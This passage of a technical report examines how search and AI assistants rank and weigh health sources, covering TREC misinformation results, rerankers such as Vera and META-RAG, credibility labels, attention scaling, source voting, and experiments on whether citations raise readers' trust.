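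For 2022, the organizers asked whether WD-40, an oil-based lubricant, helps arthritis. Their evidence that it doesn't was a page on WD-40's own website. A rule excluding all sellers would have removed that page, although a company has little reason to lie when it tells people not to use its product.

The main measure, compatibility, is the similarity between a system's ranking and an ideal one. The organizers calculated it once for helpful documents and once for harmful ones, then subtracted:

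difference = compatibility with helpful − compatibility with harmful

The difference can be near zero because a system finds helpful and harmful pages about equally, as one 2021 system did when it scored 0.094 on both measures. It can also be near zero because a system retrieves neither kind, which is how *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021* (2022) interprets another system's scores of 0.006 for helpful pages and 0.022 for harmful ones. A system that finds nothing can look safe because its score for harmful pages is low.

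The table compares several approaches from 2021. Some differences don't match exactly because of rounding.

| Method | Helpful | Harmful | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.122 | 0.144 | −0.022 |
| Keyword search, then reranking by relevance | 0.195 | 0.153 | 0.043 |
| Keyword search in a collection chosen for credibility | 0.164 | 0.123 | 0.040 |
| Separate models for usefulness, support for the treatment, and credibility | 0.137 | 0.095 | 0.042 |
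| Vera, using the known answers | about 0.298 | about 0.040 | 0.259 |

Plain keyword search slightly favored harmful pages. Better relevance ranking found more of both helpful and harmful pages, since a page promoting a useless remedy can be exactly on topic. Restricting the search to a credible collection raised the helpful score by about a third but cut the harmful score by only about 15%. An approved list this broad can therefore improve results while leaving most of the harmful material in place.

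The fourth method, from the University of Geneva, cut the harmful score by a third. Its credibility model combined a list of trusted sites with a program trained on web pages that people had rated.

Other attempts to score quality did less well. A team from Valencia compared pages with a reference document that met four quality criteria, and *UPV at TREC Health Misinformation Track 2021* (2021) concludes that the criteria were probably ineffective. A year earlier, a Copenhagen team combined scores for relevance, credibility and misinformation. According to *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (2021), both weighted averages and reciprocal rank fusion tended to move helpful pages up the rankings at the expense of keeping harmful ones down.

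The 2021 results cover only 32 questions, because the assessors ran out of time for 15 of the original 50 and found no harmful pages for another three. Small gaps between methods may be random, but Vera's lead is too large to dismiss as chance.

### Predicting the answer before ranking the pages

Vera differs from the other systems in the table because it checks whether each page agrees with the correct answer. Pradeep, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Vera*, had found that models trained on standard relevance data can promote harmful misinformation even when the training pages are mostly credible. Their system works in three steps:

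1. Keyword search finds candidate pages.
2. A language model reorders the pages by relevance.
3. Another model predicts whether each page is helpful or harmful, and the system moves it up or down accordingly.

In the 2020 track, which used news articles, Vera's best entry scored 19.2 points, or 68%, higher than the next system. In 2021, Vera also beat a ranking made by people who had limited time to search for correct pages by hand.

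However, Vera required the correct answers in advance. The 2021 team rewrote each question to fit the answer the organizers had supplied. A search engine isn't given the correct answer when a parent asks about stem cells.

*Learning Trustworthy Web Sources to Derive Correct Answers and Reduce Health Misinformation* (Zhang, Vakili Tahami and colleagues, 2022) describes software that learned which websites were trustworthy from older questions with known answers. The software then used those websites to predict the answers to the 2021 questions, and promoted pages that agreed with its predictions.

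The predictions were right 76% of the time, and the ranking scored 0.129. That score is three times the previous best for a system without an answer key, but half of what Vera scored with one. *Reducing Health Misinformation in Search Results* attributes only part of the shortfall to wrong predictions, because a related method scored just 0.176 even when given the correct answers.

By 2022, a language model could supply better predictions. Pradeep and Lin automated Vera with a GPT model (*Towards Automated End-to-End Health Misinformation Free Search with a Large Language Model*). In that year's track, GPT-3 predicted 86% of the answers correctly. The best automatic ranking scored 0.350 for helpful pages and 0.089 for harmful ones, compared with 0.199 and 0.149 for keyword search (Clarke, Maistro and colleagues, *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track*). These scores aren't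 comparable with those from 2021 because the questions and the judging changed.

The same group also entered versions marked "neg", apparently with the predicted answers reversed. The difference for one version of Vera fell from 0.224 to −0.139, far worse than keyword search. A system that promotes pages agreeing with a predicted answer will promote harmful pages when the prediction is wrong.

For many common remedies, a model's prediction may still be worth relying on. On 150 questions from the tracks, search engines were right 50% to 70% of the time and language models about 80% (*Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions* (2025)). Current models would probably do better, though some may have been trained on these public questions.

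Predicting the answer first is much riskier when the facts have changed. If a regulator approved a stem cell treatment last week, a model trained last year would predict "not approved", and the system would rank the regulator's new page lower. The parent would get an outdated answer with sources that seem to confirm it. A developer could reduce this risk by turning off the prediction for questions about approvals, recalls and other fast-changing topics.

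### META-RAG

Other systems rank medical studies by the strength of their evidence. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *META-RAG*, borrowed ideas from meta-analysis, a statistical method for combining the results of several studies. Their system retrieves 15 articles for each question from a collection of over four million in PubMed, then ranks them in three steps:

1. **Reliability:** each article gets 1 to 7 points for its type of publication, plus extra for being recent. A language model then judges the methods, for instance whether researchers assigned treatments at random.
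2. **Disagreement:** a language model labels each article as supporting, opposing or irrelevant to each possible answer. The software removes articles that cause a lot of disagreement, unless their reliability scores are high.
3. **Fit:** a language model compares the patients, treatments and outcomes in each article with those in the question. The system combines this score with reliability to set the final order.

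For the disagreement step, the software calculates how much the disagreement *D* would fall without a given article:

reduction = (D with all articles − D without this one) / D with all articles

Suppose four small studies support stem cell infusions and one large, careful trial finds no benefit. Removing the large trial would eliminate all disagreement, so its reduction is 1, the highest possible. Removing a supportive study would leave a more even split, so its reduction is negative. The software would therefore delete the large trial, the best of the five studies, unless the trial's reliability score was high enough to prevent it.

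In an ordinary meta-analysis, the large trial would carry more weight because its result is more precise. Sun and colleagues assumed the same precision for every study because most articles don't report the figure the team needed. As a result, only their reliability score keeps a lone good study from being outweighed, and that score depends partly on a language model's judgment.

They tested the system on multiple-choice medical questions. The table shows the percentage answered correctly in one set, MedQA, based on 300 questions for Llama and 5,000 for the Qwen models.

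| Model | No articles | Articles in random order | Articles ranked by the model itself | META-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38.7 | 32.6 | 38.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.1 | 28.8 | 28.5 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.6 | 47.2 | 49.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62.1 | 60.3 | 60.2 | 64.3 |

The headline gain of 11.4 percentage points is how much better Llama did with ranked articles than with articles in random order. Compared with no articles, Llama gained 5.3 points, the two larger Qwen models gained 0.5 and 2.3, and the smallest Qwen model did worse. These gains are slightly inflated because the researchers tested each model with one, two, three and four articles and reported the best result.

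Much of META-RAG's benefit may therefore come from limiting the harm that poorly chosen articles do. GPT-4o-mini got over 90% of the exam questions right without any articles, so the researchers expected little or no gain for it. Stronger models have even less to gain on questions like these.

When the researchers removed one step at a time, Llama's score fell from 44.0% to 40.0% without the reliability step, 38.7% without the disagreement step and 34.7% without the fit step. With 300 questions, the difference between the first two removals could easily be chance. But the result suggests that matching the patient matters at least as much as the type of study.

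### Evidence grades for sports injuries

In *From Evidence-Based Medicine to Knowledge Graph*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) built a sports rehabilitation system that includes a simpler reranker. They collected documents on 21 conditions, such as hamstring strains and tennis elbow, and graded each by hand from its abstract. Guidelines and expert consensus got an A, systematic reviews a B, randomized trials a C, studies that follow groups of patients over time a D, and everything else an E.

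The reranker multiplies a passage's relevance score by 1.035 and subtracts a penalty for its evidence grade. The penalty is zero for A and rises by about 0.129 with each grade, to 0.515 for E, so a better grade can outweigh only a small gap in relevance. For example, a grade A guideline with a relevance score of 1.0 gets a final score of 1.035. A grade D study with a relevance score of 1.3 gets about 0.96 and ranks below the guideline, but with a relevance score of 1.5 it would get about 1.17 and rank above it.

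The researchers used software to set the penalties. They gave it pairs of passages for 983 questions, one that supported the answer and one that didn't, and it adjusted the penalties to rank the supporting passages higher. Their only firm rule was that a lower grade could never have a smaller penalty than a higher one.

They then tested the reranker on 327 other questions. On their measure, guidelines and reviews that supported the answer made up 47.3% of the top 12 passages, up from 36.2% when passages were ranked by relevance alone. Evenly spaced penalties, whose size the researchers tuned, reached 41.8%.

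Zhang, Song and colleagues credit this advantage to learning the penalties from data. But the learned penalties are also evenly spaced, so a hand-set penalty of about 0.124 per grade would produce exactly the same order. The gain must have come from choosing a better penalty size. A small developer could probably get most of the benefit by testing a few sizes.

The full system's top ten results included 81.2% of the supporting passages, compared with 64.3% to 74.1% for five other systems. Removing the evidence-grade reranker lowered this only to 81.0%, so most of the advantage came from other parts of the system, such as better methods of finding relevant passages. Removing it also reduced the share of key facts in the answers from 83.0% to 82.2%, and the match with the patients, treatments and outcomes in the reference answers from 78.8% to 76.8%.

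GPT-4o wrote the test questions from passages in the collection, so the collection contained good evidence for every question. Another language model labeled which passages supported each answer. When people relabeled the passages for 80 questions, the system still ranked first of the three compared. Five experts rated its answers to 20 questions between 4.66 and 4.84 out of 5, but they didn't rate answers produced without the reranker.

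The grades cover only the type of study, and the researchers suggest adding finer judgments like those in GRADE.

### Using these methods on the open web

None of the parent's three pages is a study, so a system designed for PubMed would have no suitable grade for the regulator's alert and might put it in the bottom category with the clinic's page. To work on the open web, a reranker would need categories for different kinds of publishers and pages, such as official guidance, hospital information, patient accounts and treatment sellers.

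Developers could use data to set a ranking penalty for each category of source. They would need a large set of health questions for which physicians had marked useful and misleading pages. The penalties should also depend on the question, since a clinic is a good source on its own prices.

The sports rehabilitation system also searches guidelines separately from other evidence, then merges the two sets of results before reranking. This approach would transfer well to a general assistant, which could run a separate search of official and clinical sources so that the regulator's alert reaches the reranker even if fifty clinic pages have more relevant titles.

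META-RAG's fit step would also be useful, because it could check whether a page concerns children with autism or adults with another condition. But the disagreement step would be dangerous on the open web. If eight clinic pages praised the infusions and one regulator warned against them, the warning would look like the outlier.

### What companies say about their sources

OpenAI says little in public about how ChatGPT ranks web pages for ordinary users' health questions. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes medical records, privacy and testing by physicians. OpenAI covered much the same subjects when it launched Health in ChatGPT across the United States in July. Connecting a medical record can help ChatGPT tailor an answer to a patient, but it doesn't make the web pages behind the answer more reliable.

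OpenAI is more specific about its products for professionals. ChatGPT for Clinicians, which is free for verified US clinicians (Quartz, 2026), can use peer-reviewed studies, public health guidance and clinical guidelines. ChatGPT chooses among these automatically, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians*. This description doesn't rule out other sources.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare* describes a version for hospitals and other organizations, which can connect their own approved policies and care pathways. This gives a hospital something close to its own approved list. The software again selects the published sources, without the user filtering them.

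Smaller companies advertise stricter limits on their sources. MediSearch's *For Medical Professionals* says the company's tool is trained on medical literature, "not the whole internet", but gives the number of articles as both 20 million and 40 million. Vera Health, which is unrelated to the Vera ranking system, says it retrieves from peer-reviewed literature and guidelines and grades the evidence. These are sales claims, and even if they are accurate, the tools could still use bad papers. For example, a tool limited to peer-reviewed articles could have cited the Cureus paper on bixonimania before the journal retracted it.

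Little independent evidence shows how these specialized products choose sources. The tests that companies and reporters mention mostly concern medical advice. Vera Health, a competitor of OpenAI, cites a February 2026 study in Nature Medicine that found ChatGPT's health version underestimated the urgency of some emergencies. In July, OpenAI's Ashley Alexander told reporters that the company's latest GPT-5 models recommend emergency care in more than 99% of the cases where they should (Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*). The two results may apply to different versions, and neither shows which sources the product used.

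Researchers could easily test whether ChatGPT for Clinicians finds better sources than ChatGPT. They could give it the stem cell questions from the Simon Fraser University study and count the links to treatment sellers, which made up 24% of ChatGPT's links in the original study. A much lower share would show that the clinical search finds better sources, though a parent without a medical license still couldn't use it.

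### The cost of being strict

Strict rules work best for common conditions, which have many good sources. Zhang, Song and colleagues give the example of a parent asking about exercise for a child who has just had heart surgery. As of 2024, most of the evidence on this question came from observational studies, and authoritative guidelines had only recently begun to appear. A filter that accepted only guidelines and systematic reviews might have removed nearly everything useful, or left a guideline written for adults.

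Reranking handles this situation better. If every available study has a grade of D, they all get the same penalty and stay in the same order. The assistant can still use the best evidence there is, provided it tells the parent how weak that evidence is.

Some articles in the sports rehabilitation collection were behind paywalls. The researchers could read them only through their institutions' subscriptions, and they had to leave the text of the passages out of the public version. A company without such subscriptions may have only the abstract, which often omits details about harms. Even if the company pays for the full article, the parent who follows the link may be unable to check the claim without paying.

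Ranking sources by quality is riskier for people who search in smaller languages. We can learn little about them from the TREC results, because the organizers treated non-English pages as not relevant, as they explained on the TREC Health Misinformation Track's forum in 2020. An approved list built from English sources might leave a parent who writes in Twi with no local pages. The parent could learn about the evidence on stem cells from a translated American page, but not which treatments Ghana has approved.

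Quality scores based on past performance also favor established publishers. A system like the one by Zhang, Vakili Tahami and colleagues has to learn which websites to trust, and a new patient charity has no record to learn from. A clinic's sponsored article would share the score of the newspaper that ran it. Developers could limit both problems by scoring the page as well as the site, and by reserving a few search results for new sources that a medical reviewer has checked.

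## How can a model be made to weigh the sources it reads?

Reranking can place the regulator's alert above the clinic's page, but the model may still receive both and draw on either in its answer. A developer can influence how much the model relies on each by labeling the pages, training the model to use the labels, adjusting the model's internal calculations or taking a vote among the sources. All these methods depend on a quality score, so it matters who supplies the score and what happens when it's wrong.

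### Labels in the prompt

The simplest method is to put a label in front of each page before the model reads it. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, used three labels: high, medium and low credibility. Their rule starts with a page's relevance, from 1 to 3, and lowers it if the page is old. It then compares the result with the reliability of the source, also from 1 to 3, and keeps the lower number:

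credibility = min(relevance after the deduction for age, source reliability)

A clinic's page that scores 3 for relevance and 1 for reliability gets a 1 overall. A reranker might instead use a weighted average, in which a title that closely matched the parent's question could make up for the page's low reliability.

One of their tests used 480 multiple-choice questions based on news quizzes. The models read a mixture of real articles and fakes written by language models. In the hardest version, three-quarters of the articles were fake. The researchers knew which articles were fake, so they could label every source correctly. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly in the hardest version.

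| Model | No help | More relevant articles first | Labels in the prompt | Labels, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23.1 | 42.7 | 40.8 | not trained |
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9 | 26.5 | 21.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.4 | 30.8 | 22.7 | 48.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4 | 37.3 | 31.5 | 61.3 |

Without help, these models scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Labels alone helped all four models, but changing the order of the articles helped more. On another set of questions, which had many irrelevant documents but no fake news, labels cut Llama 2 7B's score from 31.2% to 17.6%. Finer labels, with scores from 0 to 9, gave worse results than the three levels in 12 of 16 comparisons.

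These models date from 2023. GPT-3.5 got 45.0% of the fake-news questions right when told to analyze each document's credibility before answering. Current models often reason before they answer, so they may make better use of labels. For health questions, a label such as "treatment seller" might work better than a grade, because it shows which claims to doubt.

### Training a model to use the labels

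Pan and colleagues called their main method credibility-aware generation. They collected about 15,000 training examples and gave GPT-3.5 each example's question, labeled documents and correct answer. GPT-3.5 wrote an explanation of the answer that took the labels into account, and they trained smaller models to produce such explanations.

The models were trained with labels that reflected only relevance, but they also made good use of labels about fake news. That is encouraging for health, where a developer couldn't train a model on every kind of bad source.

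But wrong labels made the model less accurate. On questions that required several documents, the trained Llama 2 7B was right 62.6% of the time with correct labels and 34.0% with labels that search software had assigned by relevance. A model trained to follow labels would presumably also follow a "high credibility" label on the clinic's page.

Pan and colleagues argue against deleting low-scoring pages, since some contain useful information. Their results support this for the trained models but not always for the others. On questions where outdated pages were the main problem, GPT-3.5 scored 76.9% when the software deleted those pages and 67.3% when it kept and labeled them. The trained Llama 2 7B kept them all and scored 82.6%. A company using a model it can't train might therefore do better by deleting low-scoring pages.

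### Turning down the model's attention

A language model uses a mechanism called attention to set how much each part of its input affects the next word. It makes this calculation many times in parallel, in units called attention heads. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reduces the attention that some of these heads give to pages with low credibility scores, without retraining the model.

Their method first converts the scores to a scale from 0 to 1:

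scaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Suppose the clinic's page scores 2, the forum thread 4 and the regulator's alert 10. The scaled scores are 0, 0.25 and 1. The software multiplies the attention on each page by that page's scaled score, leaves the attention on the parent's question unchanged, and adjusts the results so that they add up to 1 again.

| Part of the input | Attention before | After multiplying | Attention after |
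|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's page | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Forum thread | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Regulator's alert | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Parent's question | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

The formula always gives the lowest-scoring page a scaled score of 0, even if it's a good page. If three hospital pages scored 8, 9 and 10, the selected heads would give no weight to the page that scored 8.

To select the heads, Deng and colleagues ran 100 questions with a false document in the input. For each head, they measured how much the probability of the wrong answer fell when that head ignored the document. The selection mattered for some models. On one set of questions, Llama 3 8B scored 36.9% when the researchers changed only the selected heads and 22.4% when they changed them all.

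The main tests paired each general-knowledge question with four Wikipedia passages and one false article written by GPT-3.5. On the TriviaQA questions, Llama 3 8B got 64.3% right with the Wikipedia passages alone. Adding the false article cut this to 36.8%, below the 55.7% it got with no documents. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each defense recovered, first with correct credibility scores and then with scores from GPT-3.5.

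| Defense | Correct scores | GPT-3.5's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in the prompt | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Removing pages with low scores | not tested | 57.7 |
| Scaling attention | 64.4 | 62.2 |

The large advantage with correct scores is less impressive than it looks, because removing the false article would have left the four Wikipedia passages, which gave 64.3% by themselves. With GPT-3.5's scores, scaling attention beat removal by 1.4 to 4.5 percentage points across three models and two sets of questions. Those scores may have been unusually accurate, because the same version of GPT-3.5 wrote the false articles and judged them. A clinic's page that mixes accurate biology with exaggerated promises would be harder to score.

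The method also requires access to the model's internal calculations. A small company that reaches a commercial model through an API can't use it.

Several later projects focus on the scores. *CrEst* (2025) estimates credibility through weak supervision, which uses imperfect but easy-to-collect signals instead of hand-checked labels. *AuthorityBench* (2026) tests how well language models recognize a source's authority. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) addresses the risk that a fact-checking system learns to rely too heavily on who published a claim, as a shortcut. Such a system would misjudge the CDC's page about vaccines and autism.

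### Taking a vote among the sources

Another approach is to keep the sources separate. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called RA-RAG, in which the model answers the question once for each source, using only that source's documents. The software discards answers that the documents don't support, groups those that mean the same thing, and adds up the weights of the sources behind each group. It then selects the answer with the largest total.

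Suppose a clinical guideline with a weight of 0.9 says that a treatment doesn't work, and two forum posts with weights of 0.4 each say that it does. The guideline wins by 0.9 to 0.8. If someone copies the forum claim into a third post, the forum's answer wins by 1.2 to 0.9, although nobody has added any evidence.

RA-RAG's actual weights are a little more resistant to copying. It estimates each source's reliability as a number between 0 and 1 and converts it with this formula, where *N* is the number of sources:

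weight = N × reliability − 1

With one guideline and three posts, *N* is 4. The guideline's weight is 4 × 0.9 − 1 = 2.6, and each post's is 4 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.6, so the guideline outweighs the three posts combined by 2.6 to 1.8. But a fourth copy of the post raises *N* to 5, and the posts then outweigh the guideline by 4.0 to 3.5.

The result therefore depends heavily on how the developer defines a source. If the whole forum counts as one source, it gets one vote however many posts repeat the claim. If ten clinics publish the same press release on ten websites, they get ten votes unless the software recognizes the copies. Schuster and colleagues' training against repetition wouldn't help here, because the software counts the votes outside the model.

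RA-RAG can also limit the vote to a fixed number of sources, starting with the most reliable ones that have an answer. With a limit of three, the vote would include the guideline and two posts, but not the other copies. This also reduces computation, since the model doesn't have to write a separate answer for every website.

The system scores the sources' reliability by comparing them with one another. It starts by giving them all equal weight and searches each one for answers to a set of factual questions. For each question, it treats the answer with the most total weight behind it as correct. It then calculates how often each source agreed with those answers, ignoring questions for which it found no answer in that source, and uses the results to update the weights. It repeats the process until the weights stop changing.

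The method doesn't require anyone to check the facts by hand, but it assumes that errors don't dominate the vote. Suppose the sources are four clinics and a regulator, and all the questions are about stem cells for autism. If the clinics outvote the regulator every time, each clinic gets a reliability of 1 and a weight of 4, while the regulator gets a reliability of 0 and a weight of −1. In the next round, the regulator's vote lowers the score of whichever answer it supports. A developer could reduce this risk by estimating reliability from a broad range of medical questions and including many independent health bodies.

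Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on three sets of general-knowledge questions, using 200 questions from each to estimate reliability and 1,400 to measure accuracy. They generated true and false documents and assigned them to simulated sources. In one version, each source was right either 10% or 90% of the time. They report that RA-RAG consistently did better than ordinary retrieval, an unweighted vote and other methods when the sources differed in reliability. They also tested the reliability estimates on real sources. But simulated sources with their own error rates are quite different from clinics that copy one another.

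Scores for sources could also come from user feedback. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) raises a source's score when the source contributes to correct answers and lowers it when the source contributes to errors. This could work for questions whose answers people can check. But parents can't easily tell whether an answer about stem cells was right, and hopeful parents might raise the clinic's score by giving positive feedback.

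### Sorting guideline facts into tiers

A search system that reads only clinical guidelines can still extract facts incorrectly. In *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (August 2026), Hu, Wang and colleagues described a system for Chinese diabetes guidelines that grades each fact by how reliably software extracted it. The grade doesn't measure the strength of the medical evidence.

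Language models first turn the guidelines into short statements, such as "patients with hyperuricemia: use diuretics with caution". The software scores each statement from 0 to 1 in two ways. The structure score measures whether the statement has a sensible form, for example with a drug where a drug belongs. The support score combines three signals:

support = 0.3 × agreement among models + 0.2 × frequency in the guidelines + 0.5 × human review

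quality = 0.3 × structure + 0.7 × support

A statement needs a quality score of at least 0.85 for the core tier and 0.70 for the extended tier, and anything lower goes into the exploratory tier. Human review counts as 1 if an expert has accepted the statement and 0.5 if nobody has reviewed it. Without review, a perfectly formed statement that every model extracted and that has the highest possible frequency scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.825, so it can't enter the core tier until an expert accepts it.

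This safeguard stops working if nobody has reviewed any statement in a batch, because the software then drops human review from the formula and gives its weight to the other signals. Statements from a new guideline edition can then reach the core tier through agreement among models alone. In a sample from the 2024 edition, experts judged 859 of 1,888 extracted statements to be wrong. In 57 of those, the models had turned advice for particular patients into advice for everyone.

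The prompt also tells the model to base its answer on core statements, use extended ones as support and never present exploratory ones as definite. For doses, contraindications (reasons not to use a treatment) and side effects, the model can use exploratory statements only as background. If the guidelines don't provide enough support, the model should tell the user rather than speculate.

Hu, Wang and colleagues compared the full system with the same model, GLM-4-Plus, without retrieval. The full system omitted the required fact for 5.3% of questions and contradicted the guidelines in 2.7% of answers, compared with 16.3% on both measures without retrieval. Two diabetes specialists, who didn't know which system had written each answer, gave the full system an average rating of 4.68 out of 5 and the model without retrieval 4.21.

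Most of that gain came from retrieval. Adding the tier instructions to the prompt reduced contradictions from 4.7% to 2.7%, a drop that could be due to chance. Ranking statements partly by quality had a clearer effect, cutting omissions from 8.3% to 5.0%. The researchers built the questions from statements already in the system, so the system always had the facts it needed. GLM-4-Plus also helped extract the statements, wrote the answers and judged most of the results, although the specialists' ratings provide a separate check.

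The test had no false web pages, but its rule for high-risk facts could still be useful on the open web. There, a developer could forbid an assistant to give a dose that appears only in a forum post or on a seller's page.

### Rewarding a model for finding stronger evidence

Developers can also train the model to search for better evidence. In *Med-R³*, Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. They trained small models in three stages, concentrating first on medical reasoning, then on searching, and finally on combining the two.

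In the second stage, part of the reward depends on the evidence hierarchy. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, assigns each retrieved document a level from 1 for systematic reviews to 6 for expert opinion. The reward is the average of 7 minus the level:

evidence reward = average of (7 − level)

If a search returns a systematic review (level 1), a randomized trial (level 2) and a case report (level 5), the documents earn 6, 5 and 2 points, for an average of 4.33. A search that returned only the review would average 6. A second reward, based on how much of the reasoning uses retrieved facts, discourages the model from searching too narrowly.

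Like other rankings by study type, this one has no obvious level for a regulator's alert, so training could steer the model away from such alerts. The levels DeepSeek-V3 assigned to 150 documents agreed fairly well with those assigned by two clinical researchers (a weighted kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Lu and colleagues tested the models on medical exams, rare diseases, clinical cases and HealthBench. The averages for Qwen2.5-7B show how much each kind of training helped.

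| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No extra training or retrieval | 28.65 |
| Imitating worked examples | 43.86 |
| R1-Searcher (general search training) | 46.34 |
| ReSearch (general search training) | 49.98 |
| Med-R³ without the evidence reward | 54.20 |
| Med-R³ | 56.03 |

The evidence reward therefore accounts for 1.83 points of the improvement. On HealthBench, it raised the score from 37.7 to 41.0. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, averaged 64.41 with Med-R³, compared with 55.38 for GPT-4o-mini, a now old OpenAI model.

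The models searched a chosen collection of research papers, Wikipedia articles, medical books and guidelines. None of the tests required them to reject a seller's false claims. Even with this collection, the trained 14B model sometimes ignored high-quality evidence, which physicians blamed for 14% of the 300 wrong answers they reviewed. In one example, it relied on a 2020 observational study and overlooked a large randomized trial from 2023. In another 33% of the answers, it found the right documents but misinterpreted them, for instance by treating an association as a cause.

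### Testing on real false pages

Pan, Deng and Hwang's teams used false documents written by language models or simulated by the researchers, and the two medical systems worked with selected sources. Researchers could test each method on more realistic material, such as the harmful pages written by people in Amirshahi and colleagues' tests and the pairs of conflicting real web documents in HealthContradict. They could run each method with a current model, first with correct quality scores and then with some scores reversed. The results would show how accurate the scores must be for a method to do more good than harm.

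### Declining to answer, or reporting the disagreement

Voting systems need a rule for close results. RA-RAG lets an individual source answer "I don't know", but once a source gives any other answer, the vote produces a winner, however small the margin. A guideline that wins by 0.9 to 0.8 gives the same final answer as one that wins by 0.9 to 0.

A developer could require the winning answer to hold at least two-thirds of the total weight. At 0.9 to 0.8, the guideline's answer has only 53%, so the assistant would report a disagreement. With three forum posts at 0.4 each, the false answer has 57% and also fails the test. It would need five copies of the post to win.

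Whether to answer at all should depend on the cost of a mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs *c*, and declining costs *a* because the parent may look for advice somewhere worse. Answering is better when:

p > (c − a) / (c + 1)

Suppose a correct dose scores 1, a wrong dose scores −9 and declining to answer scores 0. The assistant should then give a dose only if it is more than 90% sure. If declining scores −2, because the parent will probably ask the clinic instead, the threshold falls to 70%. In an emergency, declining can be nearly as harmful as a wrong answer, so the threshold falls close to zero. An assistant that can't identify the cause of a child's breathing trouble after an infusion should still tell the parent to get emergency help. These scores are invented, and a developer would need doctors to help set real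 ones.

Reporting that sources disagree is often more useful than declining to answer, but sellers could exploit this. If an assistant calls a question disputed whenever pages disagree, a clinic could make a settled question look open by publishing enough dissenting pages. The assistant should therefore count a source as evidence of a medical dispute only if the source meets a minimum standard of quality. It can still report what a seller claims, as long as it identifies the seller.

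For the parent asking whether stem cell infusions are safe, the answer might read: "The regulator has not approved these infusions for autism and has described infections in people who received them. Clinics that sell the infusions call them safe, but the pages I found cite no trials in children with autism." This wording limits the harm from a wrong quality score because the parent can see who made each claim and who sells the treatment.

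## Do citations help readers judge an answer or only make it look trustworthy?

The main argument for citations is that readers can check an answer and anyone can hold a publisher to account for what it wrote. A parent who reads that clinics call the infusions safe, for example, can follow the link, see the price list and discount the claim. The opposing argument is that most readers never click, and that a row of links impresses them even if they have never heard of the sources. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, call this effect a "veneer of rigor".

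Both arguments can be right, since a few readers may check the links while the rest take them on trust. Links help the parent decide only if they raise trust in right answers more than in wrong ones. If they raise trust in both equally, the parent becomes more confident but no better at spotting a mistake. Agnoli and colleagues found that AI Overviews with links scored about the same as those without, so a link alone is weak evidence of accuracy.

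### Do links raise trust?

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how citations affect trust with 303 people in March 2024. Each participant typed ten questions of their own into a website, read short answers from ChatGPT and rated their trust in each from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations per answer.

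Each citation appeared only as a number in brackets until the participant moved the mouse over it to see the web address. Some participants got addresses relevant to the answer, while others got random ones that the software took from earlier participants' questions.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance, so a single citation seems to produce most of the increase in trust.

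Ding and colleagues also report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their evidence for this is weaker. In their statistical model, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with none, and random ones by only 0.13, which could be due to chance. They directly compared random citations with no citations only once, using only answers whose citations people had checked, and found no significant difference. They also treated each person's ten ratings as independent in the model, although people who rate one answer generously tend to rate the others generously too. This makes all the differences look more certain than they are.

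Participants checked citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, and they trusted those answers less. This doesn't show that checking causes distrust, because people chose whether to check. A parent who already doubts an answer about stem cells has more reason to check its sources than one who believes it, and will probably rate it lower too. An answer that sounds wrong could also make people both check it and trust it less.

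Ding and colleagues compared people's ratings of the answers just before and just after one they had checked. They found no significant change, even among people who had discovered a random citation. To measure the effect of checking itself, researchers would have to randomly assign half of the participants to open the sources.

Li and Aral ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024. They randomly divided people into six groups, and every group read the same nine texts from Google's AI search, on subjects such as inflation, gun control and how often adults need vaccines. One group of 814 saw the answers without links, and another of 785 saw them with links. The other groups saw colored highlighting, feedback from other users, an explanation of how AI search works, or the same text formatted as an ordinary search result. Participants rated each answer's accuracy,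 believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

Links raised the score by 0.09 points, equivalent to one reader in eleven giving a score one point higher and the rest giving the same score. The increase was not statistically significant for the two questions closest to health, which were about vaccines and universal healthcare. The experiment is therefore good evidence that links raise trust slightly in general, but not that they do so for medical advice.

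Bad links had no detectable effect on trust. When the researchers replaced one link in an answer with a broken or irrelevant one, trust fell by only 0.02 points. People whose first answer contained a bad link didn't trust it significantly less than people whose first answer had only good ones. This was a mild test, since it changed just one link per answer. Readers did pay some attention to the links, because those who had them spent about six seconds longer on each page and clicked slightly more.

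In an answer about vaccines, Google recommended a tetanus booster every ten years for people aged 19 to 26, although the page it cited gave a much wider age range. A careful reader could have caught the mistake, but a 50-year-old who trusted the answer might have skipped a booster.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

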